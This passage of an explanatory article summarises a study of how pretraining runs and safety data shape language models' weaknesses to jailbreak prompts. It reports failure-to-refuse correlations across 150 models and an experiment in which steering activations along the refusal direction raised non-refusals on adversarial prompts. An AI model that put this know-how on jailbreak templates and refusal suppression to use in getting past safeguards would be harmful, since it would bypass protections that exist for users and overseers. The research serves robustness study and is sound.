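Comparing two training methods on the same base model is especially important because base models can have different weaknesses even when they are pretrained on the same text. To study this, Chang and colleagues' main experiment used 25 collections of pretraining text, with three one-billion-parameter models pretrained separately on each. They then gave every model the same SFT and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

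They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The failure rates for all the prompts make up a profile of the model's weaknesses. They then correlated the profiles of every pair of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 replies per prompt.

| | Copies of one pretraining run | Separate runs on the same text | Separate runs on different text |
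|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Chance that a prompt which works at least 90% of the time on one model also does on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Copies of the same pretrained model had nearly identical weaknesses, even though their safety training used the examples in different orders. Models from separate pretraining runs had clearly different weaknesses, and whether the runs used the same text made little difference to this. However, the pretraining text accounted for about half of the variation between models in their average failure rate.

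Even a correlation of 0.811 overstates how much two runs have in common, because some prompts work well on almost any model. Many of the prompts combined one of 91 templates with one of 300 harmful requests, which let Chang and colleagues subtract the average effect of each template and each request. After that subtraction, the correlation was 0.946 between copies of one run but only 0.421 between separate runs on the same text. A model's most successful template was also the most successful on another copy of the same run 67% of the time, but on a separate run with the same text only 27% of the time.

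The cause seems to be chance variation within a particular training run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and the same order of text. Tiny differences in how the processors carried out the calculations still made the runs diverge, and the average pairwise correlation among the three models was only 0.844.

The judge overestimated how often these models complied. It counted 55% of a sample of replies as answers, while human labelers counted 30%. Repeating the same mistakes on similar replies could have made copies of one run look more alike than they were. But in another check, on 1,200 hand-labeled replies from four models, copies of one run still had more similar profiles than separate runs.

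The similarity between copies suggests that safety training often leaves gaps that depend on the pretrained model it starts from. Preference training probably doesn't create all of these weaknesses from nothing, but the experiment can't separate its effects from those of SFT because all 150 models had been through both SFT and DPO. The weaknesses may not be visible before safety training. Chang and colleagues tried to predict each run's weaknesses from its base model, but the predictions fell short of the standards they had set in advance.

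### How the refusal direction carries these weaknesses

Part of the difference between runs appears in the refusal direction. Chang and colleagues changed one model's activations along this direction while it wrote its replies. Lowering the component along it by two standard deviations raised the share of non-refusals on adversarial prompts from 48% to 74%, and raising it by the same amount lowered the share to 21%.

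They then took pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same text. For each prompt, they set the component in one model to the level, in standard deviations, that the same prompt produced in the other. The first model's weaknesses became more like the second's, and the correlation between them rose about 49% of the way from the value for separate runs to the value for copies of one run. When they assigned the levels to the wrong prompts, the two models' weaknesses became less alike.

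About half of the difference in weaknesses between runs therefore depends on one number per prompt. This is stronger evidence of a link between prompts and the refusal direction than the earlier studies of individual adversarial suffixes, but it covers only one-billion-parameter models trained on one collection of text. Repeating the measurement before and after DPO would show whether preference training changes how much each prompt weakens refusal, or only refusal's starting level.

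### Where safety data outweigh the pretraining run

The similarity between copies holds only if their safety data stay the same. When Chang and colleagues compared models from one pretraining run that had different safety examples in SFT, the correlation fell to 0.558, well below the 0.811 for separate runs with the same safety data. The pretraining run still mattered, since the correlation fell further, to 0.470, when both the run and the safety data differed.

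Almost all of this fall came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where models from the same pretraining run with different safety data had a correlation of 0.390. On human-written templates from another collection, their correlation was 0.821, slightly higher than for models from separate runs with the same safety data. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, and the replacement did not. Safety data therefore seem to determine a model's weaknesses mainly on prompts similar to the training examples, while the pretraining run matters more on other prompts.

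Testing preference training on a single base model keeps these inherited weaknesses constant, but the results may not apply to other base models. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed about 2% of the time on another copy of the same run and about 25% of the time on a separate run with the same text. To learn whether preference training generally makes a particular kind of attack more effective, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several pretraining runs.
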